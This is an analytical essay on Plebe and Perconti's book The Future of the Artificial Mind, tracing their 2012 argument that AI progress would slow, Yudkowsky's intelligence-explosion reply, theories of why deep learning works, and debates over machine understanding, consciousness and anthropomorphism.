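# Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti's The Future of the Artificial Mind (2022)

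## The book, its authors and their 2012 argument that AI would slow down

*The Future of the Artificial Mind* is a book on artificial intelligence and the study of the mind by Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, two philosophers at the University of Messina in Sicily. CRC Press published it on 9 June 2022 and lists it at 254 pages, more than fifty of which are references, starting on page 179. Booksellers list it for college and university readers. According to the publisher, the book is about the social and technological challenges of the recent wave of AI, and the last chapter is about a future in which intelligence is everywhere and it is hard to identify who or what has it.

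Judging by the contents list, more than half of the book is history. "The Landscape" introduces basic terms such as mind, representation and computation. "When the Computer First Meets the Mind" covers logic and the work of Alan Turing. The next two chapters, "The Early Shaping of Cognitive Science by Artificial Intelligence" and "Contending Philosophical Frameworks Within Artificial Intelligence", cover the later rival schools of AI. "An Unexpected Renaissance Age" deals with the recent successes, "Humans, Machines, and Social Cognition" with trust, human-like robots and sex, and "Towards the Hardest Things" with consciousness and morality in machines. The renaissance was unexpected for Plebe and Perconti, who had argued in print ten years earlier that AI would slow down.

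Plebe took a degree in electronics in Rome in 1981 and a doctorate in the philosophy of language in Palermo in 2004. He builds computer models of how brains recognise objects, learn first words and make moral choices. Perconti is a philosopher of mind who works on consciousness and on social cognition, the ability to interpret and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them.

Plebe's models are neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from other units, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. For each example, it compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Most AI progress since 2012 has come from deep learning, the training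 of neural networks with many layers.

In 2012 Plebe and Perconti argued against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that machines able to design better machines would soon become far more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes the reasoning from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, but wrote that the prediction might fail if hardware progress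 levelled off because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

### The slowdown thesis

Plebe and Perconti set out their doubts in *The slowdown hypothesis* (2011), an extended abstract of a page or two posted on a blog. The full chapter appeared in the "Skepticism" part of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

Plebe and Perconti are not convinced by any of the arguments from philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus that AI could never reach its main goal, a mind like the human one. They think progress in neuroscience leaves human-like machines possible, but they doubt that such machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Their slowdown thesis is that each success in simulating the mind reveals how much is left to explain, so progress slows. They support it with three cases from the history of neuroscience and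 AI.

They begin with vision. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed microelectrodes in an area of a cat's visual cortex called V1. *Wider Than the Sky* (2025) describes their surprise that cells there responded to lines, particularly lines at specific angles. Hubel and Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1981, and by 1980 other researchers had simulated such cells mathematically. According to the 2011 abstract, more work of this kind was not enough to match human vision artificially, although it had seemed that it would be. No similar discovery followed in forty years, research concentrated on V1, and V1 turned out to do only a small and simple part of the work of seeing.

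Plebe and Perconti changed their argument about this case within a year. In the abstract, they write that beyond V1 almost nothing is known or rigorously simulated. In the 2012 chapter, they omit that sentence and include a diagram of thirteen simulated visual processes, with models dating from 1973 to 2007, many of them for brain areas well beyond V1. They use the diagram to argue instead that vision research keeps branching into new fields. They included only simulations that stick closely to known brain processes, and they admit that the choice of branches is largely subjective.

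The breakthrough for language is a small experiment that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He wrote a program that produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, and ran them together without breaks. A neural network received the words one at a time and had to predict the next word. The network was recurrent, meaning that the activity of its inner units at each step was copied and fed back in at the next, so it kept a trace of the recent past. The code for each word contained no information about its meaning or grammar.

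Exact prediction was impossible, since many words can follow "woman", so Elman compared the network's output with the true probabilities of each next word. On a measure where 1 means the two are exactly proportional, the network averaged 0.916. Elman then examined the internal activity that each word produced and found that it formed clusters. Nouns were separate from verbs, and within the nouns, living things were separate from objects and humans from animals. When Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took the same position in the clusters that "man" had. Elman also included a colleague's warning that averaging the activity over many contexts, as the analysis did, could produce such clusters even without learning.

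Plebe and Perconti call this a breakthrough in a toy model, and say that no model in the following twenty years achieved anything comparable. Later systems made minor improvements by becoming much more complex. One reader, who admitted to having only glanced at Elman's paper, commented under the abstract and doubted that the experiment was a breakthrough, since learning which words tend to follow which is not the same as learning syntax. If the reader is right, the experiment is weaker evidence that progress later slowed down.

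Their remaining case is the single nerve cell. In 1947 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley began measuring electrical currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to take electrodes. By 1952 they had equations for the flow of sodium and potassium. According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (2022), these accurately described the nerve impulse's time course, its threshold, how it travels, and the short pause before a cell can fire again. Plebe and Perconti regard this as the biggest success in the mathematical modelling of the brain, and find it odd that nothing of similar importance followed. In 2011 they wrote that the most important events in the cell, such as how neurons pass signals to each other and grow branches, had no mathematical model. In 2012 they made the much weaker claim that such models were missing "or are oversimplified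 and limited".

The chapter adds a piece of mathematics. It treats intelligence as a set of separate processes, each with a performance score b between 0 (useless) and 1 (as good as the reference standard). The distance left to cover, D, is the sum of the shortfalls:

D = Σ (1 − b)

Research raises every score over time. But every T years a fraction φ of the processes each give rise to a new one, either because a process that looked simple turns out to have parts or because the search for one process uncovers another. In the formula, the number of processes multiplies by 2φ every T years. With φ = 0.6 and T = 5, one of the chapter's settings, a single process becomes about 38 within a century, and D rises. In a second version, later discoveries count for less and new processes appear less often, and D stays around 1 for the whole simulated century.

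The equations give less support for a slowdown than the graphs suggest. The first version assumes its conclusion, because if the number of processes keeps growing exponentially and every new one starts from nothing, D has to grow eventually, however fast researchers improve the old ones. As Plebe and Perconti point out, D also measures the gap only against processes that somebody has already identified. It can therefore rise while machines get better every year at every task on the list, because the list gets longer. Plebe and Perconti offer the equations as a picture of how a field could slow down, not as a law of scientific discovery.

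Plebe and Perconti attribute some of the slowdown to a broadening idea of intelligence. Early AI worked with a narrow idea, close to calculation, and by that standard results accumulated quickly. Psychologists have since widened it to include emotional, musical, spatial and social abilities, and the 2011 abstract adds consciousness. This is a reasonable point about building a human-like mind, but it is a much weaker objection to the singularity hypothesis, which requires a machine that excels at designing machines and does not require musical ability.

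Plebe and Perconti anticipated the objection that AI might escape the slowdown by aiming only at the skill of designing algorithms. They answered that no artificial system had shown this skill even at an early stage, and that tools for automatic programming merely helped human programmers write code. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-playing system Watson were impressive, but Plebe and Perconti did not count them as steps towards general intelligence, because IBM had tailored each to a single contest and neither worked in any way like a brain. This was a fair description of AI in 2012, but it is a reason to expect a slowdown only if AI systems remain unable to design algorithms.

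Plebe and Perconti's dismissal of Deep Blue and Watson also reveals the premise behind most of their argument, that engineers must understand a mental process before they can build a machine that performs it. Fast hardware is useless, they argue, without clear ideas of what the brain's circuits compute. Yet one of their three cases suggests otherwise, because Hodgkin and Huxley's equations reproduced the nerve impulse before anyone knew the mechanism. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025) notes that the equations were purely mathematical and did not specify what the structures in the cell membrane were. Elman also did not program the difference between nouns and verbs into the network.

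Plebe and Perconti concede that there is "no knockdown argument" that the slowdown is intrinsic to building intelligent machines, only good empirical evidence so far. They are therefore generalising from only three past cases. They chose these cases themselves, and human beings did the research in all of them.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The editors printed a short, sharply worded response by Eliezer Yudkowsky directly after the chapter. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion for years. He argues that diminishing returns to intelligence are easy to postulate but much harder to reconcile with history.

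Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative of early humans with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, lived in Africa some four million years ago. The first brains evolved more than a hundred times as long ago. If returns diminished steeply, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the evolution from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, but it took far less time. Yudkowsky argues that selection pressure stayed roughly constant and that a fourfold increase in brain size brought substantial returns.

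The other half of Yudkowsky's reply concerns feedback. In human evolution and in the history of technology, the force doing the improving stayed outside the thing it improved. When an AI designs its successor, the improved system can do the next round of improving. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 new ones. Even at that ratio, without control rods to absorb neutrons, the reaction would grow exponentially until the reactor melted down. AI would avoid a similar explosion only if returns dropped sharply just past the human level, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why they should. He says that some sceptics leave the feedback loop out of their models, while others invent plausible mathematics that would have mispredicted the past. He puts Plebe and Perconti in the second group. They arguably belong in the first as well, since D has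 no term for machines that do research.

Yudkowsky's reply is strong against the premise about understanding, because natural selection produced minds without understanding any of their processes. It is less successful against the mathematics, because he reads the chapter as plotting the intelligence gained against the effort put in, while D measures how many known gaps remain.

The evolutionary evidence is also limited because it stops at the human level. It shows that returns did not collapse on the way up to us, but the singularity hypothesis needs them to stay high beyond that point. David Chalmers, the philosopher who gave the hypothesis its most careful defence, made this an explicit assumption. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase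 in the capacity to design the next generation. If it holds, each machine can build a better one. Yampolskiy defends the singularity on the whole, but he expects improvements to become rarer and smaller once the easy ones are used up. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Yudkowsky had demanded a realistic model from the sceptics, whereas Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders, which seems right for a claim this large. Yudkowsky moved partly towards this position in a longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

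A small calculation, found in neither the chapter nor the reply, shows how much depends on those returns. Suppose each generation of machines is 1.0006 times as capable as the one before, a figure borrowed from the reactor example. Capability doubles after about 1,156 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006) and grows about 400-fold after 10,000. Now suppose instead that capability starts at 1 and the first improvement adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Capability then never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, had already used halving gains to show that a machine could improve itself forever and stay bounded. The comparison also shows that early evidence can mislead. The bounded process reaches 1.5 at the first step and stays ahead for 1,155 generations, so anyone judging by the first thousand would wrongly expect it to grow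 further.

Economists' growth models now make the dispute more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an explosion as a state in which better technology keeps raising the growth rate of technology itself. Even the reactor does not meet this definition if every generation takes equally long, because its growth rate stays constant. Vinge expected each generation to arrive sooner than the last, which would meet it. The 2026 model calculates one return to research for efficiency and another for capability, and an explosion follows if and only if both exceed 1. Both returns shrink as β rises, where β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Plebe and Perconti in effect use their three cases to argue that β is large, but neither they nor Yudkowsky, in his reply, estimate its size.

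## How deep learning changed the authors' view of what machines can do, 2019 to 2023

Plebe and Perconti's chapter on the slowdown thesis appeared in 2012, the same year that a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a margin few researchers had expected. The publisher's summary of their 2022 book describes a renaissance "after decades of stagnation", with machines that surpass people at visual recognition. Chapters 4 and 5 (pages 61 to 144) cover the history behind this change. Judging by the contents list, they start with the perceptron and backpropagation, include a dispute about how children learn past tenses, and end with vision, games and language.

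### From the perceptron to ImageNet

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. A heading in The Future of the Artificial Mind mentions its "backlash", presumably the 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot compute some very simple functions. For example, a perceptron cannot switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If each input alone pushes the sum past the threshold, both together push it further, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are on.

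A hidden layer, a set of units between input and output, solves this. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Such a network was hard to train because the examples give the right answer for the output but not for the hidden units. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change that error. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect.

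In a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights of 0.5 and 2, an input of 1 produces 0.5 at the hidden unit and 1 at the output. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice that amount, because the second weight multiplies it. The same increase in the second weight raises the output by half that amount. Backpropagation therefore changes the first weight four times as much. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to 1.435.

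The past tense dispute also began in 1986, when Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs without giving it any rules. At one stage the network added "-ed" to irregular verbs that it had previously got right, as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that this happened because the experimenters had switched abruptly from ten mostly irregular verbs to hundreds of mostly regular ones. They also pointed to mistakes that no child would make, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They argued that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for the rest. Their criticisms of the experiment were good, but the network had no hidden layer, so its failures were weak evidence of what deeper networks could learn.

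For a long time, though, the evidence favored the critics. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024), neural networks produced only modest results for much of their history and often did worse than programs built on explicit symbols and rules. In 2012, Plebe and Perconti treated Elman's recurrent network as a breakthrough in a toy model that led nowhere. The network is among the keywords for their book, where it probably comes under the heading "Neural Networks that Remember", before a chapter on systems that learned language in much the same way, by predicting words.

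In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories, and could make five guesses. The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered was wrong on 15.3 per cent of the test images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It had eight layers of adjustable weights, which they trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Their training method, backpropagation, was 26 years old, but the quantity of data and the computing power were new.

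Within three years networks were making fewer errors than people on this test. A Microsoft network reached an error rate of 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with the usual human figure of 5.1 per cent. However, the human figure comes from one trained volunteer who labelled 1,500 images, and the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. The publisher's phrase about visual recognition is therefore too broad. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* more carefully says that deep networks have beaten humans on standard image benchmarks and world champions at chess and Go.

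The range of these successes matters more to Plebe and Perconti than any one score. In 2012 they discounted Deep Blue and Watson because IBM tailored each to a single contest. Deep learning is harder to discount on those grounds, since engineers use backpropagation for photographs, board games and text.

### Why many layers help

The book's section "Why Deep Learning Works" is on pages 121 to 125. Layers would add nothing if each unit only computed a weighted sum, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single one. Each hidden unit therefore also applies a nonlinear function to its sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed how much depth can then help. The example is a line of points that alternate between two classes, so the network's output has to rise and fall many times. Extra units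 in the same layer add swings, while extra layers can fold the line repeatedly, doubling the number of swings with each fold. For 1,024 points, a network with 20 layers of two units each makes no errors. Shallow networks get at least a sixth of the points wrong unless their number of units grows exponentially with the number of folds.

The indexed keywords of the book also include "Betti numbers" and "renormalization group", which point to two more general theories.

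Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, measure a network's complexity by the shape of the region it classifies as positive. They add up the region's Betti numbers, which count its separate pieces and its holes of each dimension. The letter I is one piece without holes, D has one hole and B has two, so their totals are 1, 2 and 3. B and I side by side have two pieces and two holes, for a total of 4.

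With n inputs and a single hidden layer of h units, the total grows at most as fast as hⁿ. In deep networks it can grow as fast as 2ʰ. For two inputs and 20 hidden units, ignoring constant factors, that is 400 compared with about a million. Bianchini and Scarselli add that the known limits on how well a network performs on new examples do not depend on its depth. Deep networks may therefore gain complexity without becoming much worse at generalising.

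They call their results "nonconclusive", partly because they proved the limit on shallow networks only for certain activation functions. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) later showed that the gap between shallow and deep networks also holds for the now common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It also finds that widening a network of fixed depth cannot produce exponential growth.

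A more serious problem is that the bounds are not very informative for networks of realistic size. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, and h⁷⁸⁴ stays above 2ʰ until the network has about 10,500 hidden units. Below that size, the theorem does not rule out a shallow network as complex as a deep one. It also describes what a network could compute with some choice of weights, without showing that training will find those weights. *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018) notes that the bounds cover only the sum of the Betti numbers, so it is unclear what they imply about pieces and holes separately, or about what a network can learn.

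The renormalization group is a method from physics for working out a system's large-scale behaviour by repeatedly averaging away small details. The Ising model, for example, is a simple model of a magnet as a grid of "spins" that each point up or down. A physicist can replace every block of four spins with one spin that summarises them, then repeat the process on the new grid. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argue that deep networks may do something similar. Early layers detect small features such as edges, and later layers combine them into more abstract ones while dropping irrelevant detail.

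Their mathematics applies to stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units for the data and a layer of hidden units, and gives every combination of the two an energy, with lower energy meaning higher probability. The mapping is one equation:

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

Here v stands for the visible units or original spins, and h for the hidden units or summary spins. E is the machine's energy, H is the energy of the original spins, and T is the physicist's rule that links original spins to summary spins. If T has this form, the hidden units and the summary spins have the same probabilities.

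Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on patterns from the Ising model. Each hidden unit came to depend on a local block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, although the network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours. The network could roughly reconstruct the large-scale pattern from the 25 top units alone.

The experiment is better evidence than the equation. The equation defines T in terms of E, so it holds for any weights, including random ones, and cannot explain what training achieves. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) make a related objection by constructing examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations but do not perform renormalization. In their tests, patterns from a trained machine agreed with renormalization at the largest scales but differed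 at smaller ones. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) found that a trained machine moved the temperature towards the critical value at which the magnet loses its magnetism, whereas renormalization normally moves it away from that value.

The theory also has a narrow scope. It deals only with learning from unlabelled data, while Krizhevsky's network learned from labelled photographs. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that physicists usually apply renormalization to systems with many symmetries, which ordinary data lack. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues also use renormalization, but they argue that depth alone is not enough to produce truly abstract representations.

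Plebe had already reached a similar conclusion about the theories as a whole in *The Unbearable Shallow Understanding of Deep Learning* (2019), written with Giorgio Grasso. Plebe and Grasso consider two popular explanations for the success of deep learning, faster hardware and discoveries in neuroscience, and find both relevant but insufficient. They think mathematical theories are the most promising approach, but that the results so far are scattered and apply only to very limited classes of networks. They conclude that most of what would explain deep learning "is still to be understood".

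This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the slowdown thesis's premise that engineers must understand a mental process before they can reproduce it. By 2019 Plebe accepted that deep learning worked very well across many fields and that nobody could explain why. *From Coding to Curing* (2023), which Plebe co-wrote, describes how engineers write less of a program's behaviour themselves and concentrate on the data from which a network learns it.

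Researchers still have no complete explanation of deep learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call current understanding "primitive" and say that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. They are more hopeful than Plebe and Grasso because they see a theory emerging that predicts averages over a whole network, as physics does for a gas. They also point out that engineers built steam engines before a theory of heat explained them. If deep learning follows this pattern, the lack of a theory is no reason to expect progress to stop.

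### Engineering tools in the study of the mind

The change is clearest in *Deep learning and cognitive science* (2020), where Perconti and Plebe argue that researchers who study the mind should learn from the engineers, though in 2012 they had expected the reverse. They compare deep learning to an exaptation, a biological trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly. Engineers likewise developed deep networks to get results, with little interest in psychology, and the networks later proved useful for studying perception and language.

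Their main example is vision, where the 2011 abstract had described almost everything beyond the brain area V1 as unknown. Perconti and Plebe now say that deep convolutional networks are "by far the closest" to the patterns of activity in the brain's visual system. These networks, which include Krizhevsky's, apply the same small feature detectors across an image. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects also predicted the responses of nerve cells in monkeys' higher visual areas.

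Perconti and Plebe think cognitive science should explain why this works. The networks have no body, do not act, ignore context and process still images, and many philosophers regard bodies and action as essential to perception. The puzzle is real, but it depends on how much the similarity between networks and brains means. Bowers et al. (2022) argue that a network can predict brain activity well while working very differently, and that deep networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological experiments on vision. This seems right as a warning. A network and a brain that both distinguish animals from vehicles will show some matching patterns whatever their methods, so a good prediction is only a first step towards an explanation.

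*The New Associationism* (2026) suggests a way to learn from deep learning without this problem. It agrees that deep learning's successes have finally fulfilled the promise of neural networks, or at least of many-layered ones trained with backpropagation. But it leaves aside whether the brain contains anything like a convolutional network and considers what the successes show about learning in general. The past tense dispute looks different at that level, since deep networks have learned a great deal of language without anyone giving them the rules.

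### Whether the machines understand

Good performance does not settle whether a machine understands. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese room, which the book discusses on pages 36 to 40. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a book of English rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer running a program does the same, so Searle concluded in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding.

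At the start of chapter 1, Plebe and Perconti list the Chinese room, Turing's imitation game and the singularity as cases that reveal "a kind of ideological resistance" to the idea of artificial intelligence. They suggest that people accept artificial intelligence as long as it merely extends human intelligence. It is odd that they include the singularity, because they had argued against it on empirical grounds ten years earlier.

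In *Do Machines Really Understand Meaning? (Again)*, Perconti and Plebe (2023) say that the success of deep learning has revived decades-old objections without adding any new arguments. They attribute the revival to the social impact of the machines, and say that the objections prove inadequate when compared with the kind of meaning that deep networks learn.

Only the last of these claims can answer Searle, because an argument's age and the motives of those who repeat it don't determine whether it is correct. The claim has some merit. In the Chinese room, somebody wrote the rules in advance, and the shapes of the characters have nothing to do with what they mean. A neural language model stores each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts the numbers in training, so that words with similar uses end up with similar lists. Elman's network did this on a small scale when it put the invented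 word "zog" where "man" had been.

The book's account of mental representation fits such networks well. In chapter 1, Plebe and Perconti define a representation as an abstract rule that links kinds of input from the environment to kinds of behaviour. In an animal, patterns in the nervous system physically carry out the rule. A network's weights could do so too, but so could the rule book in Searle's Chinese room. The definition is therefore too broad to show that networks understand in a way that the man in the room does not.

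Searle had also adapted his argument to neural networks as early as 1990. He imagined a gym full of people who pass signals to each other as the units of a network do, and pointed out that none of them would understand Chinese. A natural answer is that no single nerve cell understands Chinese either, so any understanding must belong to the whole system. This answer applies equally to the original room with its rule book and doesn't depend on anything specific to deep learning.

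The psychologist Gary Marcus raised more practical objections in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), arguing that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". Slides from Arizona State University (2022) summarise several of the complaints. Deep networks often learned superficial patterns, and did worse at video games, board games and trivia questions after modest changes. They also had trouble with hierarchical structure and with open-ended questions about a text. Unlike Searle's argument, these objections imply predictions, and the prediction of a wall turned out to be wrong. By 2024 neural language models were getting top scores in medical and law exams. Those scores make it much less likely that superficial patterns explain everything a model does, though they don't prove that it has stopped relying on them.

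More recent critics mostly accept that the models perform well but deny that this amounts to understanding. Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, distinguishes competence with language from meaning that exists for the system itself. Masi relies on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Somebody who looks up a word in a dictionary of an unknown language finds only more unknown words, so something outside the dictionary has to connect them with the world. Cameras, robot bodies and human feedback may improve a model's performance, but Masi thinks that real meaning probably also requires conscious experience. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues the opposite, that language models have genuine semantic intelligence without any experience, but concedes that this requires revising the inherited concept of understanding.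 Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "understanding" should mean.

Krzanowski (2025) raises the most difficult objection for Perconti and Plebe, and it does not depend on consciousness. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* uses the example of someone who copies hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and has a goal, but the signs still mean nothing to the copyist. Meaning also requires that a statement can be right or wrong about something. Krzanowski argues that models which only optimise probabilities have no commitment to truth, and that readers supply the meaning.

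The example shows that consciousness is not enough for meaning, but not that language models lack meaning. That conclusion depends on the separate claim about how they work. The claim is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, because that training penalises unlikely words, not false statements. It is less plausible for models also trained on mathematics and programming tasks with automatic checks, where training penalises wrong answers. Even there, a proof checker only compares symbols with other symbols, and Krzanowski could reply that this does not connect the word "tree" with trees.

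## Consciousness, social minds and intelligence that nobody owns

In chapter 1, Plebe and Perconti define a mind as a set of capacities such as attention, perception, consciousness, imagination, judgment and language. A rabbit's mind differs from a child's in how these capacities develop and fit together. Having a mind also means experiencing using them from a first-person point of view. Consciousness is therefore both one of the capacities and a condition for having a mind. On this definition, a chatbot that had excellent language and understood every sentence it produced, but had no experience, would have part of what makes up a mind without having one.

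A social identity also requires a mind. According to the chapter, people play social roles because others describe them in terms of beliefs, desires, emotions and promises. For example, someone can be a debtor only if others believe they have promised something.

The chapter borrows Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a city and makes mental representations its inhabitants. Plebe and Perconti define a representation as an abstract rule linking input to behaviour, and compare it with a mathematical function, which pairs the members of one set with those of another. A frog, for example, snaps at small dark things that move, and the representation is the rule that pairs such things with snapping. The nerve cells that fire when a fly passes carry out the rule but are not the representation, much as ink on paper is not the number seven. The frog needs no inner picture of a fly, so the definition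 also suits philosophers who think that minds consist mainly of bodily action.

It is harder to reconcile with another passage in the same chapter, where representations belong to a subject that tries to find its way in the world. A rule needs no subject, since even a thermostat, which has none, pairs cold air with switching on the heating. Plebe and Perconti mention an alternative view, which they associate with Hegel, that the mind is a property of the world itself, the "breath of the world", rather than the product of a subject. They say that cognitive science does not rest on this idea, but their forecast at the end of the book comes close to it.

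Chapter 1 also explains why such a forecast might disturb people. Modern science grew out of a humanistic project in which human intelligence directs everything, so it leaves room for AI only as a "prosthesis". Many people also believe that intelligence separates humans from the rest of nature, although research on animals has weakened that belief. This account of the suspicion's origins is plausible, but it cannot show that the suspicion is mistaken, since someone may object to a machine with no one in charge simply because it could do harm.

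### From social cognition to consciousness

The social side of the mind was already part of the case against the singularity in the 2011 abstract. There Plebe and Perconti criticise "methodological solipsism", the habit of treating a mind as a set of skills inside one individual, which engineers could amplify until they exceed human ones. They cite philosophers who hold that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the head. Two people may both think "my sister is late" and mean different women. They then argue that a human-like machine would have to be conscious. In steps, the argument runs:

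1. Human-like intelligence requires social cognition.
2. High-level social cognition works by simulation: people predict what others will do by reasoning as if in their place.
3. Simulation requires an inner space in which to reason, the same one that people use when they talk silently to themselves.
4. That inner space is consciousness.
5. Human-like intelligence therefore requires consciousness.

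Plebe and Perconti link this to the slowdown thesis by adding that research on consciousness keeps uncovering difficult new problems, such as why experiences have a subjective quality.

The reader who doubted the importance of Elman's experiment also rejected this argument, commenting that consciousness cannot make it any harder to build an intelligent machine. If intelligence requires consciousness, the reader argued, anyone who builds an intelligent machine will have built a conscious one. If it doesn't, engineers can ignore consciousness.

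The objection is only half right. Engineers would not have to finish an intelligent machine and then spend more decades making it conscious. But a requirement can still be the hardest part of a job. Anyone who builds a working aeroplane has automatically solved the problem of lift, and that problem still helped to keep people on the ground for centuries. If every intelligent machine is conscious, the first conscious machine cannot arrive later than the first intelligent one:

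T(conscious) ≤ T(intelligent)

So a good reason to think that conscious machines are a century away would also be a good reason to think the same of intelligent ones. Plebe and Perconti don't give one. They argue that consciousness is hard to explain, but that would delay conscious machines only if engineers had to explain consciousness before they could build it. This is the premise about understanding again, and deep learning has made it doubtful. A network trained to predict people might acquire whatever inner space the task requires without anyone knowing how.

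The inference from an inner space to consciousness is also weak. In a well-known test for young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children pass if they say that Sally will look for it in the basket. A program of a few lines can also pass, by storing both where the marble is and where Sally last saw it, and using the second location to predict where she will look. The program attributes a belief to Sally and has a place to store it, but hardly anyone would call it conscious.

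Plebe and Perconti could answer that they mean a richer simulation, in which one imagines being someone else. People probably often do this. Whether machines must do it too depends on what "human-like" means. If it means working as people do, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, but then it has little bearing on machines that only have to design better machines.

### Robots, trust and moral choices

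Plebe and Perconti keep the link between consciousness and social life in the book. According to the contents list, chapter 7 opens with seven pages on "Self-consciousness and Social Cognition". About three pages on machine consciousness follow, which is enough to state a position but hardly enough to defend one. The chapter then has eight pages on artificial morality and closes the book with three on "Future Souls". Chapter 6 has six pages on fear, enslavement and trust, followed by three on artificial anthropomorphism and three on robots and sex. The two chapters together fill 34 pages, compared with 84 for chapters 4 and 5.

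According to the publisher's summary, Plebe and Perconti ask whether people will fall in love with android dolls and what it will be like to travel in cars that treat people as passengers. Two of their papers discuss related questions in more detail.

The first is about anthropomorphism, the attribution of human psychological features to other things. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, call it "literally wrong" but defend it as a fast and useful way of making sense of behaviour. They describe three automatic triggers: movement like that of a living thing, anything that resembles a face, and the ability to follow someone's gaze and share their attention. These work whether or not a mind is present, which is why people see faces where there are none. Bruni and colleagues recommend that robot designers use the triggers as a guide to making bodies that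 people find easy to read and programs that detect the same cues in people.

Their examples from animal research suggest that anthropomorphism is sometimes correct. Jaak Panksepp detected rats chirping at around 50 kilohertz, far above human hearing, and called it laughter. Rats made the same sound when people tickled them, and when researchers electrically stimulated brain circuits for positive emotion that most mammals share. If that is laughter, Panksepp's description was a discovery and not a useful mistake. An editorial on this and related papers, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism*, describes Bruni and colleagues as holding that anthropomorphism is "inherently a logical mistake". In fact they deny this, because people who complain that their phone is exhausted know that it isn't a person.

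Robots are a harder case than rats. Panksepp could check the chirps against brain circuits that rats share with humans. But designers give a robot eyes that follow people to set off the trigger, so the eyes are no evidence of a mind. The list of triggers also leaves out conversation, so it covers android dolls much better than chatbots, which need neither a face nor a body.

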